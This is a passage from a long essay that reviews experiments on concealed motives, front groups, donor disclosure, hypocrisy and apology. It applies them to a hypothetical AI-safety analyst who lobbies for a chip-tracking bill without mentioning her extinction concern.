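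Opponents can also stop people from forgetting the source. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which the meta-analysis includes, the experimenters reminded some people of the untrustworthy source just before asking for their opinions again. Agreement fell by 0.21 among those they reminded and rose by 0.11 among the others. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the pattern fits the idea that recovery depends on people no longer connecting the message with its source. A company fighting the Chip Security Act could give the same kind of reminder by mentioning the memo at every hearing.

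Party loyalty may help people forget a warning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on false news stories, found that the labels helped briefly before partisan bias returned. So an aide whose boss already supports the bill may be among the first to stop thinking about the memo.

Kumkale and Albarracín tracked opinions about the issue, not about the speaker. Their results suggest that the claim about chips and China's army can regain influence, but they don't show that anyone comes to trust a discredited source again. The mechanism even suggests that the argument will recover while the analyst's credibility does not. The argument recovers because the aide stops connecting it with the analyst, and seeing her name on his calendar restores that connection.

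The bill could therefore regain support while the analyst remains unwelcome, because a retired officer or customs official can make the security case without reminding anyone of her. She would be harder to replace as an advocate for a treaty on superintelligence, because the case for the treaty would rest partly on her judgement about a danger nobody can yet inspect.

The sleeper effect is also a poor reason to hide a motive. An advocate who mentions her extinction concern at the start gives up the chance of a delayed recovery, but the disclosure evidence suggests that she also avoids most of the initial loss. *The continued influence effect and situation models* proposes that listeners who know early how credible a source is build this into their understanding of what happened, while those who find out later store it separately, and the link between the two then fades. An early admission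 might therefore colour how the aide hears everything that follows, but he would have no hidden motive to discover later.

### When the motive is not money

Most of this evidence concerns people who hide a wish to make money. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) even defines persuasion knowledge as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. The analyst, by contrast, is hiding an unselfish motive. She thinks that everyone might die, including the aide, and she won't make money if the bill passes.

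People may find such a motive easier to forgive. Readers resent disguised advertising partly because somebody used their trust for profit, and the aide has no such complaint. He may think the analyst is wrong about AI and still believe she means well. People reacted in roughly this way when the mayoral candidate with environmental ties defended the river. They found him sincere but gave his argument less weight. That experiment is a better guide to the analyst's case than most advertising studies because it involved a cause, though a polluted river is a much more familiar worry than human extinction.

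The aide's reaction could be worse because the motive is unfamiliar. He has dealt with salespeople all his life and knows roughly how much to discount their claims. He has had much less practice with people who think a technology might end the world, so he could easily discount their claims too much. He may also reason that a salesperson's temptation to lie is limited by the size of the commission, whereas someone who believes that billions of lives depend on a bill has an enormous reason to exaggerate a smuggling figure. The advocate's unselfishness would then count against her. Nothing in the memo shows that she would exaggerate, but the aide can't rule it out by reading the memo.

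Learning the analyst's motive also shows the aide what her goals are. A firm that hides its sponsorship of an article about running shoes wants to sell the shoes to the reader, who can decline. The analyst wants governments to be able to halt AI development. If the aide's boss thinks America must build advanced AI as fast as possible, the aide may turn against the analyst because of that goal, even if he finds her concealment normal. An aide who shares her fear might trust her more after reading the memo. Advertising experiments provide little evidence about such reactions, because customers already know that companies want to sell things.

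The motive also comes out differently. A sponsorship notice usually appears with the content and comes from its publisher, while a reporter reveals the memo against the analyst's wishes. Experiments on front groups are closer to the analyst's situation, and voluntary admissions are a separate case.

Eisend and colleagues found that disclosure damaged credibility more for products that people choose without much thought, which suggests that the aide might be more lenient than the public. Export controls are part of the aide's job, so he has reason to judge the security argument on its merits, while a voter who sees one headline about the memo has little reason to look further.

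## Experiments that reveal a hidden sponsor or purpose

Companies that want to defeat a regulation sometimes campaign through a *front group*, an organisation whose name or presentation hides who sponsors it and why. The public usually learns about the sponsor from a reporter or an opponent. In the experiment closest to this situation, a front group's campaign reduced readers' support for regulation, and support recovered at least partly after they learned about the sponsor. Readers also trusted the group and its sponsor less than they had before the campaign.

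### Four weeks with a front group

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest through four weekly sessions. They chose three real groups and named one real sponsor for each. The National Wetlands Coalition, with money from Exxon-Mobil, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, which the drug company Merck helped fund, opposed federal control of prescription prices. Keep America Beautiful, with Pepsi-Cola among its sponsors, favored education and voluntary clean-ups over litter regulation.

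In the first week the students gave their views on all three issues, and the researchers assigned each student to one on which they favoured government action. The students also rated the front group campaigning on that issue and the group's sponsor. In the second week some students read a warning about front groups, while the rest read a magazine column about foul language in politics. In the third week everyone read a press release that the researchers assembled from the front group's website, and in the fourth a news story revealing the group's sponsor and its real aims. The students repeated their ratings after the press release and again after the news story.

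| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Week 1, before the campaign | Week 3, after the press release | Week 4, after the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the regulation | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group's image | 4.26 | 4.52 | 4.31 |
| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
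| Sponsor's image | 5.25 | 5.36 | 5.19 |

The press release lowered support for the regulations by about a quarter of a point, but support recovered almost fully after the news story. The front groups' credibility rose by 0.37 points and then fell by 0.97, ending 0.6 points below where it started. The press releases never mentioned the companies and brought them no measurable gain, yet the companies still finished about half a point down. In the terms used earlier, readers discounted the argument, while the organisations suffered a boomerang.

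A fall of 0.6 on a 1-to-7 scale equals 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. If the aide reacted as these students did, he would trust the analyst 10 points less than if he had never met her, and his view of chip tracking would return to roughly where it had been.

The drop after the news story was about 0.85 standard deviations, which is plausible given separate research on sponsored content. In the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues, the average effect of late notices on credibility corresponds to about 0.9 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, since most of those studies compared different people and this one compared the same people at different times.

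Image ratings barely fell. They covered whether an organisation seemed well managed, successful and innovative, while the reputation and credibility scales included honesty and trustworthiness. The students apparently thought the groups and companies were about as capable as before but less honest. An aide who reacted the same way would still think the analyst knew a lot about chip smuggling, but would be less sure that she was telling him all of it.

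### How much of the argument survives

Pfau and colleagues concluded that exposure "totally negates" the influence of a front group's campaign. There is reason to doubt this, because their averages for support combine 116 students who had read the warning with 88 who had not. The unwarned students are more like an ordinary audience. Their support for the regulation fell from 5.51 to 5.13 after the press release and rose only to 5.27 after the exposure, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The overall average recovered so well largely because the warned students had lost less support at first and finished slightly above where they had started.

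If the aide responded like the unwarned students, he would keep about six of the ten points of support he gained from the analyst's briefing. This would fit the sleeper-effect studies, in which distrusted messages also kept some of their influence. But Pfau and colleagues did not test the unwarned students' recovery separately, and with 88 people, the true recovery could be well above or below a third.

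The experiment also lacked two comparison groups. Every student read the news story, so nobody knows how much support would have returned in a week without it. Opinions that shift after a single press release often drift back on their own. It is also unclear how much of the initial fall in support the press release caused, because every student read it and the researchers had selected students who favoured regulation. People selected for high scores tend to score slightly lower the next time, whatever they read in between.

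Neither problem explains much of the loss of trust. If the good impression left by the press release had just faded, the groups' credibility would have returned to about 4.78, but it fell well below that. The news story is by far the most likely cause. It named a corporate sponsor, described what the sponsor wanted and presented the group as deceptive, so a story that only named the sponsor might have done much less damage.

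The students were also reading because a researcher had asked them to. As Pfau and colleagues acknowledge, people at home pay less attention to press releases and news stories, and students' political opinions tend to be less stable than those of older adults. Both facts suggest the experiment overstates how strongly the public would react. They matter less for predicting the aide's reaction, since he reads about chip policy for a living and has held his views for longer.

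For advocates who will make more than one request, the experiment's most important limitation is that it ended in the fourth week. The analyst, for example, might return to the aide's office two years after the memo to propose a treaty. The researchers did not show the students another press release from the same group, so they could not see whether distrust weakened its next argument, and they did not ask for the ratings again a month later.

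### A warning beforehand

The warning in the second week was an attempt at *inoculation*, a technique that prepares people to resist a persuasive message before they hear it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. An inoculating message tells people that someone may try to change their minds, then gives them weak versions of the opposing arguments along with replies. This is supposed to motivate people to defend their opinions and give them practice doing so.

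The version the students read had the headline "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead". It described front groups in general, without mentioning the one whose press release the students would see a week later. The researchers attributed it to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, an organisation they had made up.

The warning worked to a small extent. The warned students felt more threatened and thought of more and better replies to opposing arguments. Their support for the regulation fell from 5.62 to 5.45 after the press release, then rose to 5.70 after the news story. After the press release they were 0.32 points more supportive than the unwarned students, although 0.11 points of that gap had existed from the start. The warning made no significant difference to their opinion of the front groups.

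An opponent of the Chip Security Act could use the same technique. A chip company might tell congressional offices that some of the people coming to talk about China are really worried about superintelligence. On this evidence, the accusation would make aides slightly harder to persuade, even if it named nobody and no memo had come out yet. They would be just as resistant to visitors who had never thought about extinction. But they might not think less of any particular advocate until they had a specific reason to.

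### Naming the donors

Political advertising involves a milder kind of concealment. Some American groups can legally run advertisements without disclosing their donors, and they often have generic names. Several teams of political scientists have tested how viewers respond when they learn more about the funding.

Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012) describes an experiment by Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov on why candidates would want an outside group to attack an opponent for them. All viewers saw the same negative advertisement about a fictional candidate, with either no sponsor, the opposing candidate's name, or the name of an invented group, Citizens for a Better State Government. The group's version helped the opposing candidate most, even though viewers found it no more persuasive. Viewers held the attack against the opposing candidate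 when he sponsored it, but not when the group did.

Audiences also tend to give unfamiliar groups the benefit of the doubt. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, the students rated the credibility of the three groups at 4.78 out of 7 before reading anything from them. Lesenyie (2024), in *Ads and Editorials*, cites an experiment in which the invented group Citizens for a Safer America was as persuasive as the National Rifle Association among people who liked the NRA. An obscure think tank can therefore expect some initial credibility with people who know nothing about it, which it could lose when they find out more.

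An unknown group's attack advertisement is less effective when viewers learn about the group's donors. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) varied how much viewers learned about the interests behind such an advertisement, and in what form. Viewers who learned about the donors gave the attack less weight. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) compared candidate sponsors with group sponsors, and small donors with large ones. Viewers learned about the donors from either news reports or a disclaimer in the advertisement. An unknown group's attack was more effective than a candidate's when viewers had no information about its donors, but only equally effective when they did.

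Ridout and colleagues also found that disclosure gave groups with small donors no advantage over groups with large ones, though viewers might have been expected to be kinder to a group funded by ordinary people. This result offers little support for the hope that the public would excuse the analyst's hidden motive because it is unselfish, but giving a small sum to a political attack is only distantly comparable to her case.

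The two teams then worked together to test the wording of disclaimers in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 2,020 people online, told them about an invented state senate race between Mike Erickson and James Cook, and showed them a professionally made advertisement attacking Erickson. One version ended with the usual line that a group called USA Forward had paid for it. Other versions added that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors", listed four top donors with the millions each had given, named Cook as the sponsor, or had no disclaimer.

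Every version of the attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. The rating fell somewhat less when viewers saw the list of donors, but the difference from the version without a disclaimer was too small to be reliable. Only 16% of people overall were willing to vote for Erickson. That share was about as high with the donor list as when Cook sponsored the attack, and in both cases it was reliably higher than among people who saw the line about undisclosed donors. A law professor had proposed that line to make viewers wary of secretive groups, but it had little or no effect.

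Viewers who saw USA Forward's donors liked it least, but their ratings were not clearly lower than those of viewers who saw only its name. The front groups drew a much stronger reaction. USA Forward's disclaimer named people and firms nobody had heard of, such as Ted Clayton and Telanova Technologies, but included neither their aims nor any accusation of deception. Viewers also read it within seconds of the advertisement. In the front-group experiment, a news story included both the purpose and the accusation.

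The contrast suggests that a funder's name does little harm until somebody explains what the funder wants. A line on the last page of the analyst's report saying that Coefficient Giving paid for it would mean nothing to most readers. For an aide who already associates that name with effective altruism and extinction, the line might do as much harm as a news story. Readers of the memo need no such background, because it contains her purpose in her own words.

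Experiments on policy questions are closer to the analyst's case than experiments on candidates. In Lesenyie's *Reading the Fine Print*, people generally believed unknown groups that advertised about an issue and accepted their advice, but a significant number rejected the argument for the policy when they learned that its sponsor was one they did not find credible.

That effect may shrink once people have heard from another source. In a 2024 experiment, Lesenyie showed 327 undergraduates real advertisements about three California ballot measures, which concerned labels for genetically modified food, city-owned utilities and the vote needed to raise taxes. Some students first read a newspaper editorial that took the opposite side. Some advertisements also named their major funders, and Lesenyie chose funders that students in an earlier survey had found credible. The editorial changed support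 for all three measures, but naming the funders had small and inconsistent effects.

Those funders were respected, so the experiment shows how little a respected backer helps, and a disreputable one might matter more. Still, most other studies used invented candidates or obscure issues, so viewers could judge only by the advertisement and its sponsor. The aide is more like the student who has read the editorial. By the time the memo appears, he has heard from chip companies, customs officials and other members' offices, and his opinion of the bill no longer depends on what he thinks of one visitor.

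### Presidents who mislead the public about war

The closest experiments on national security concern presidents who mislead the public to win support for military action, rather than front groups or donors. Scholars had long disagreed about whether voters punish such deception. Some expected the public to defer to the president on security and tolerate a good deal of deception, while others expected lies to come out and cause a backlash larger than anything the president had gained. Both sides argued mainly from historical cases, which are better evidence of what leaders feared than of how voters reacted.

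*Limited Spin* (Maxey, 2021) reports three survey experiments with members of the public. The first tested whether people punish a president for misinformation, and whether they treat *deceit*, an outright lie, differently from *spin*, which stresses some facts over others so that fewer people object. The second varied the nature of the threat, whether the president seemed to have misled people on purpose, and how the operation turned out. The third added political parties.

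People punished presidents for spin as well as for lies by giving less support to their policies. A successful operation reduced the penalty without removing it. Mistakes reduced support as much as deliberate deception did.

The finding on spin is the most troubling one for the analyst, because it fits her half-hour on China's military. She told the aide nothing false but chose what to stress. Denying her fear when asked, or giving a reason she did not believe, would have been deceit. The public in these experiments objected to selective emphasis, at least when the speaker was a president and the subject was war, so it may not be safe for an advocate even though it is common in politics.

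According to *How U.S. Presidents Try to Shape Public Opinion*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog, presidents tend to state their real reasons for using force when those reasons are popular. They play down or leave out the main reason when it would be unpopular. The analyst made the same choice when she kept back her concern about extinction. But spin about a war can also hide facts that voters need in order to judge it, such as how dangerous the enemy is, whereas the aide could judge the smuggling figures without knowing the analyst's concern.

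In Maxey's experiments the policy lost support too, whereas in the front-group experiment support for the regulations returned at most to about where it had been. The difference may come from whose policy it was. Voters' main reason to support a military operation is the account given by the president who ordered it, and they lose that reason if they stop believing him. The regulations were the government's, and the front groups were outsiders trying to stop them. Support for a chip-tracking bill with sponsors in both parties and the backing of customs officials would not depend on one analyst's credibility. It would depend more on her credibility and her think tank's if the think tank had drafted the bill and supplied most of the evidence for it, much as support for a military operation depends on the president's.

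If the Chip Security Act passed and led to the capture of a large smuggling ring, the analyst could point out that the bill had done what she promised. By analogy with the president whose operation succeeds, she would lose less credibility than if the bill had not worked, though she would probably still lose some.

### Who lets it pass

An average penalty can hide large differences between people. In *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force*, Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023) suspected that voters judge a president's lies much as they judge lies among friends and colleagues. They gave people short scenarios about a president and measured two personality traits. The first was *Machiavellianism*, a readiness to manipulate and deceive others. The second was *self-monitoring*, a tendency to adjust how one presents oneself to get the reaction one wants.

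Most people were willing to punish a president who lied. People high in either trait were far less willing, and in some cases did not punish him at all. A further analysis indicated that the difference came from their views on whether lying is morally acceptable.

This matters for the aide because self-monitoring is close to a job requirement in a congressional office. He works out which argument will appeal to which member every day, so he may regard the analyst's choice of subject as competent work. If so, he would be more forgiving than the average voter, who would see the same memo as a trick. But Yarhi-Milo and Ribar studied voters, and someone who is good at tailoring arguments may still dislike having them tailored to him.

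Their explanation is hard to reconcile with Maxey's finding on mistakes. If people punish presidents because lying is wrong, they should punish an honestly mistaken president less. Some people may withdraw support because they resent the lie, while others may decide that a president who gets such things wrong, for whatever reason, should not be running a war. People in the aide's office could react in either way, and a defence based on the analyst's sincerity would address only the resentment.

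Party loyalty also changes the penalty. In Maxey's third experiment, Republican presidents who cared mainly about their own voters had the most room to mislead. *Asymmetric Accountability*, a 2026 conference paper based on a survey experiment with 4,207 Americans, found that people penalized falsehoods less if they strongly liked their own party and strongly disliked the other.

Maxey found that voters are lenient toward a leader they already regard as theirs, but an AI safety advocate from a small think tank has no party to protect her. A popular sponsor for the bill could give her some protection, because his supporters would have a reason to dismiss the memo. However, given the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism, a Republican aide who connects her with the movement may treat the memo as proof of what he already suspected.

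Maxey measured short-term costs, and experiments of this kind cannot follow people for years. Opinion surveys can, but they are worse at isolating causes. In *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) reviewed American opinion after two decades of war in Afghanistan and Iraq. The public became more sceptical of those wars but did not turn against an active American role in the world, and support for humanitarian action held up. Disillusionment with one use of a security argument evidently need not spread to every policy justified by similar reasoning. However, many things besides misleading claims made those wars unpopular, so the surveys are weak evidence about the effect of exposing those claims.

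### Opposite aims and further aims

The front groups in the 2007 experiment hid an aim opposite to the one their names suggested, which is worse than hiding an extra reason. For example, students who wanted wetlands protected read a press release from the National Wetlands Coalition, then learned that an oil company was paying it to oppose that protection.

Suppose the coalition had turned out to be a club of duck hunters who wanted to protect the marshes so they could keep shooting there. The news story would still have revealed a hidden sponsor and an unstated motive. Many students would have found the motive distasteful, and some would have felt tricked. But the hunters and the students would have wanted the same regulation, so the students would have had no reason to think the group was working against them.

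The analyst looks like the duck hunters to an aide who wants chips tracked and has no strong views about superintelligence, but like the oil company to an aide whose boss wants America to build superintelligence as fast as possible. The boomerang effect in the front-group experiment is a better guide to the second aide's reaction than to the first's.

None of these experiments tested a hidden sponsor like the duck hunters, who support a policy for an unexpected reason. Researchers could do so by showing every participant the same press release, followed by one of three stories. The first would reveal a sponsor that opposes the policy the group seemed to favour, the second would reveal one that supports it for an unexpected reason, and the third would be unrelated. Comparing trust after the first two stories would show how much of the loss comes from the sponsor opposing the policy. Comparing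 the second with the third would show how much people mind the concealment alone.

The sponsors' losses matter for AI safety even without such a test. Exxon-Mobil, Merck and Pepsi-Cola were famous, and the students presumably already had opinions about them, yet the companies still lost about half a point of credibility after one news story about a group they helped to fund. A foundation that few people have heard of has no such familiarity to protect it. If the newspaper names the analyst's funder alongside her memo, and readers conclude that the funder shared her plan, researchers whom the same foundation funds could lose credibility too, even if they have never lobbied for anything.

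## Experiments on hypocrisy, admission and apology

In the front-group experiment, a news story revealed the hidden sponsor. The analyst could reveal her motive herself, at the first meeting or just before the newspaper prints her memo, and she could apologise afterwards. People usually lose less trust in a speaker who admits something awkward than in one exposed by someone else. In some experiments, though, speakers who admitted something did worse than those who stayed silent.

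### What people hold against hypocrites

People dislike hypocrites more than others who behave just as badly. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) explains this as a reaction to *false signalling*. People who condemn cheating gain a good reputation because they seem not to cheat themselves, and a hypocrite gains that reputation without deserving it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies behind this theory. In the first, 619 people read about possible misdeeds, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only when they knew nothing about how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than directly denying that he did it. In the third, people thought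 worse of a hypocrite who illegally downloaded music while condemning it than of a liar who did so while denying it.

The fourth study is the most useful for advocates. It added "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. People judged them no more harshly than those who did the same thing and never condemned it, so admission seems to have removed the whole penalty for hypocrisy. In the fifth study, hypocrites admitted to a different but equally serious misdeed, and this didn't help them. A confession therefore has to correct the false impression the speaker gave. The analyst wouldn't repair the damage from her memo by admitting a mistake in an old smuggling estimate.

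### Whether the analyst is one

The analyst isn't a hypocrite by the definition in these studies, because she hasn't condemned anything she does herself. The aide may find fear of extinction odd, but it isn't a vice, and worrying about everyone's survival is no less virtuous than worrying about China's army.

The idea of false signalling still partly fits her. By talking about China for half an hour, she led the aide to believe, correctly, that she cared about China's military and, wrongly, that this was why she had come. If he trusted her more because she seemed to share his priorities, some of that trust was unearned.

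She would be a hypocrite in the full sense if she had complained about other people's hidden motives, for example, if her think tank had once accused chip companies of claiming to be patriotic when they were trying to meet sales targets. *A Tale of Two Tweets*, a study of public figures whose offensive old posts come to light, asked people what would make them judge such a person more or less harshly. The factor most likely to make them judge more harshly was that the person had shamed others for similar posts.

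Ordinary people also use the word "hypocrisy" more loosely than psychologists do. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013) gave 959 psychology students short stories about people who broke their own rules. Depending on the version, the character was open about it, kept quiet or lied. About 107 students read each version.

| Share of students who called the character a hypocrite | Open about it | Kept quiet | Lied |
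|---|---|---|---|
| Parent who once used drugs and tells his son not to | 57% | 54% | 69% |
| Unmarried woman who has sex but says sex before marriage is wrong | 73% | 94% | 96% |
| Man who eats junk food and says people should eat only healthy food | 46% | 84% | 97% |
| Teacher who smokes and tells students not to | 39% | 71% | 90% |

On average, keeping quiet raised the share by 22 percentage points compared with being open, and lying raised it by another 12. Never having told a lie therefore offers only limited protection to someone who kept quiet. The parent is the exception, perhaps because his drug use was in the past and few people expect a father to bring it up. An aide who doesn't expect visitors to list all their reasons might likewise not mind the analyst's silence. However, the students only chose a label, and nobody asked them how far they would trust the character.

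The analyst's expertise may count against her. Dong et al. (2021) found that people judge competent people more harshly when their words and deeds don't match, because the mismatch looks more deliberate and self-interested. The front-group experiment suggested that an exposed organisation keeps its reputation for ability. The aide may therefore still see the analyst as capable and assume that her omission was deliberate.

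Some listeners will call her a hypocrite whatever she did. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people tend to make this charge when they want a reason to dismiss an unwelcome message. The memo would give that reason to an aide whose boss opposes the bill.

### Conduct that has nothing to do with the facts

A climate researcher's own energy use affects her credibility, even though it has no bearing on whether flying less would cut emissions. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) ran two large online surveys in which a researcher advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. They varied what respondents learned about the researcher's own energy use.

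According to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, people found researchers with small carbon footprints more credible and were more willing to follow their advice, and the differences were huge. People cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about her flying, although flying adds far more to her footprint. They may have been looking for signs that she took her own advice seriously, and don't seem to have been calculating how much harm she did.

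The aide might read the memo in the same way. If the analyst devotes one line of it to China's army and three pages to halting AI development, he may conclude that she doesn't take her security argument seriously, even though her smuggling figures are as accurate as before. Attari and her colleagues later found that a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the climate policies she recommended, so the memo might reduce support for the bill as well as trust in the analyst. They also found that a researcher who had since cut her own emissions lost much less credibility. The analyst can't limit the damage this way because she still holds the beliefs in the memo.

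### Changing the argument later

An advocate who never mentions extinction in 2026 but raises it in 2028, when she asks for a treaty on superintelligence, will seem to have changed her mind. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) examines how audiences react when leaders do this. According to the University of Utah, people read about politicians who defended a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage on either moral or practical grounds, then reversed it.

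Audiences mostly saw leaders who abandoned a moral stand as hypocritical rather than brave, because they regard such a stand as a commitment that a leader shouldn't break. Leaders who had taken a moral stand looked inspiring at first but ended up looking worse than those who had given practical reasons. According to Fradera's report on the work, Kreps and her colleagues advise leaders to avoid moral talk unless they have "true, enduring conviction".

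Security arguments for chip controls can be practical or moral. An analyst who said only that smuggled chips help China's army design missiles can add another concern later without contradicting herself. If she said that it is wrong to sell chips to a government that spies on Uyghurs, a later proposal for a treaty with that government will look more like a betrayal. How certain she sounded also matters. Kellogg Insight reports that the more certainty people express, the more they surprise others by contradicting themselves, and the more hypocritical they seem.

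Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out the details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. An aide who has known the analyst for five years has many of those details. But the memo shows that she held her larger worry all along, so she can't offer the kindest explanation, that new evidence changed her mind.

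### When candour helps and when it hurts

*Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes an experiment by the marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier that tested whether audiences object to a selfish motive or to hiding it. They gave 160 students descriptions of unnamed companies running programmes for the public good. In one, a software company paid its employees for time spent tutoring people who couldn't use computers. Some students read only that the company hoped to ease a social problem, while others read that it also hoped to expand the market for its software.

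When the company's interest was obvious, students rated the company lower if it kept quiet about that interest, but not if it admitted having it. This suggests they objected more to the pretence than to the profit motive. But students who had not noticed the interest thought less of the company if the company mentioned it.

An aide who looks the analyst up before the meeting and finds ties to effective altruism is like the students who noticed the company's interest themselves. Leicht expects most aides to do this, and if he is right, she has little to lose by bringing up extinction herself. A voter who hears her on the radio is more like the students who hadn't noticed. With him, she would do better to say nothing about extinction, at least until he learned of her concern some other way. The experiment ended before any of the students could make such a discovery, so it didn't test the effect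 of one.

People also judge a speaker more harshly when she openly defends her own evasiveness. In six studies with 3,545 people, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, compared speakers who said lying is never okay with speakers who said it sometimes is. Both groups then told equivalent lies. People judged the first group more favourably, even though only those speakers had broken their own rule. In five of the studies, the gap in moral judgements ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations.

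Few participants thought lying is always wrong, but they still took the statement that it is as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future. Speakers who defended some lies also did worse than speakers who expressed no view. Huppert and colleagues give the example of Hillary Clinton, whose opponents called her a liar in 2016 after she acknowledged that politicians say different things to different audiences.

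This seems to conflict with the finding on honest hypocrites, whose admissions did them no harm. But an honest hypocrite still says that the behaviour is wrong, while Huppert's flexible speakers said that it can be fine. The analyst could face either reaction, depending on how she words her admission. If she says "Superintelligence is my biggest worry, and I should have told you", she corrects the false impression. If she says "Everyone in this town picks the argument that suits the room", that may be just as true, but it gives the aide reason to expect the same again.

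### Scientists who state their values

The experiments closest to the case of an advocate who states her deeper concern first are about scientists. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, showed 494 Americans the final slide of a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence. The talk was about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions of the slide, he first said that either public health or economic growth should be a top national priority.

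Stating a value lowered trust in him, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale for the statement about economic growth and by 0.46 for the one about public health. Even people who shared his priority didn't trust him more for mentioning it. He lost trust mostly when his conclusion fit his stated values, as when he favoured economic growth and found BPA harmless, and usually lost none when it went against them.

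In a second experiment, 482 people saw Spence recommend either tighter or looser regulation of BPA. The statement about economic growth reduced trust in him by 1.05 points, but the one about public health had no clear effect. The public health version is closer to the analyst's briefing, since she recommends a policy and wants to protect people. But her recommendation is also what people would expect from her concern, and in the first experiment that was the combination that reduced trust.

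Five years later, Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people and a better-tested scale of trustworthiness. Spence's rating fell by only 0.12 points when he stated a value, too little to distinguish from zero. The same analysis of the original data gave a fall of 0.52. Which value he stated mattered much more than whether he stated one. People rated Spence 0.65 points higher when he put public health first than when he put economic growth first, whatever their own priorities.

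The repeat study deserves more weight because it was twice as large and didn't split its sample into small groups. But it had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and few Americans have strong feelings about BPA. Hicks and Lobato suggest that candour about values might be harmless on such a topic but damaging on a polarised one such as climate change. They also wonder whether the pandemic got people used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health, which would help explain why the penalty shrank.

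An extinction concern, like Spence's concern for public health, puts people's safety first. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* offers some support for stating such a motive. In that study, American adults read a first-person account by a scientist developing AI for medical diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent identified more with the scientist, and those who identified more were more inclined to accept the story's message. The study recommends that scientists share altruistic motives instead of credentials or ambitions. But curing patients is a familiar goal, and the analyst's reception would depend partly on how plausible her listener finds extinction.

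### Getting in first

Researchers use the term *stealing thunder* for revealing damaging information about oneself before anyone else can. Experiments in law, marketing and psychology have found that people trust someone who does this more than someone whose secret comes out through a third party. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* reports one main experiment and five supplementary ones. It found that the benefit grows if the person explains why they are confessing or how they realised they had done wrong, even without giving more detail about the misdeed itself.

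If a reporter who has the memo calls the analyst, the analyst could call the aide that afternoon. On this evidence, she should tell him what the memo says and that she is telling him now because he is about to read it in the newspaper. That reason is less impressive than guilt, but he might still prefer to hear it from her.

Admitting something damaging before others reveal it doesn't always help. In three experiments on companies, it helped only those that already had a poor reputation. Customers of well-regarded companies reacted in much the same way whoever broke the news. Among mock jurors, it made guilty verdicts less likely only when they had little opportunity to think about the case. The aide knows the analyst's good record and his job is to think about chips, so he resembles the people on whom the tactic had little effect. It worked on people more like the public, who know nothing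 about her and won't look closely.

In two studies in *A Tale of Two Tweets*, participants said an apology would soften their judgement of a public figure more if it came before anyone found the figure's posts (average ratings of 1.26 and 1.38) than if it came afterwards (0.81 and 0.75). They were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong.

### Repairing trust afterwards

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested what a person can do to restore trust after it has been broken. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play a seven-round game for money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner then chose how much to give back.

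The researchers secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Half the participants received notes before the first two rounds promising $12, so the partner deceived them as well as treating them badly. Before the third round, participants received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology ("I really screwed up"), both or neither. Even participants who kept their money learned what the partner would have returned.

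The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of participants who passed the money. The figures for messages after deception combine two of the study's estimates.

| Effect on the share who passed the money | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| A promise, without earlier deception | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
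| A promise, after deception | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| An apology, without earlier deception | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| An apology, after deception | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 | +6 |

In the third round, deceived participants were no less willing to pass the money than the others. Nobody who had just lost out twice was very trusting. As the partner went on behaving well, participants who had only been treated badly gradually began to trust the partner again, but many of those who had been deceived did not. The aide's first reaction to the memo may therefore be a poor guide to how he treats the analyst a year later.

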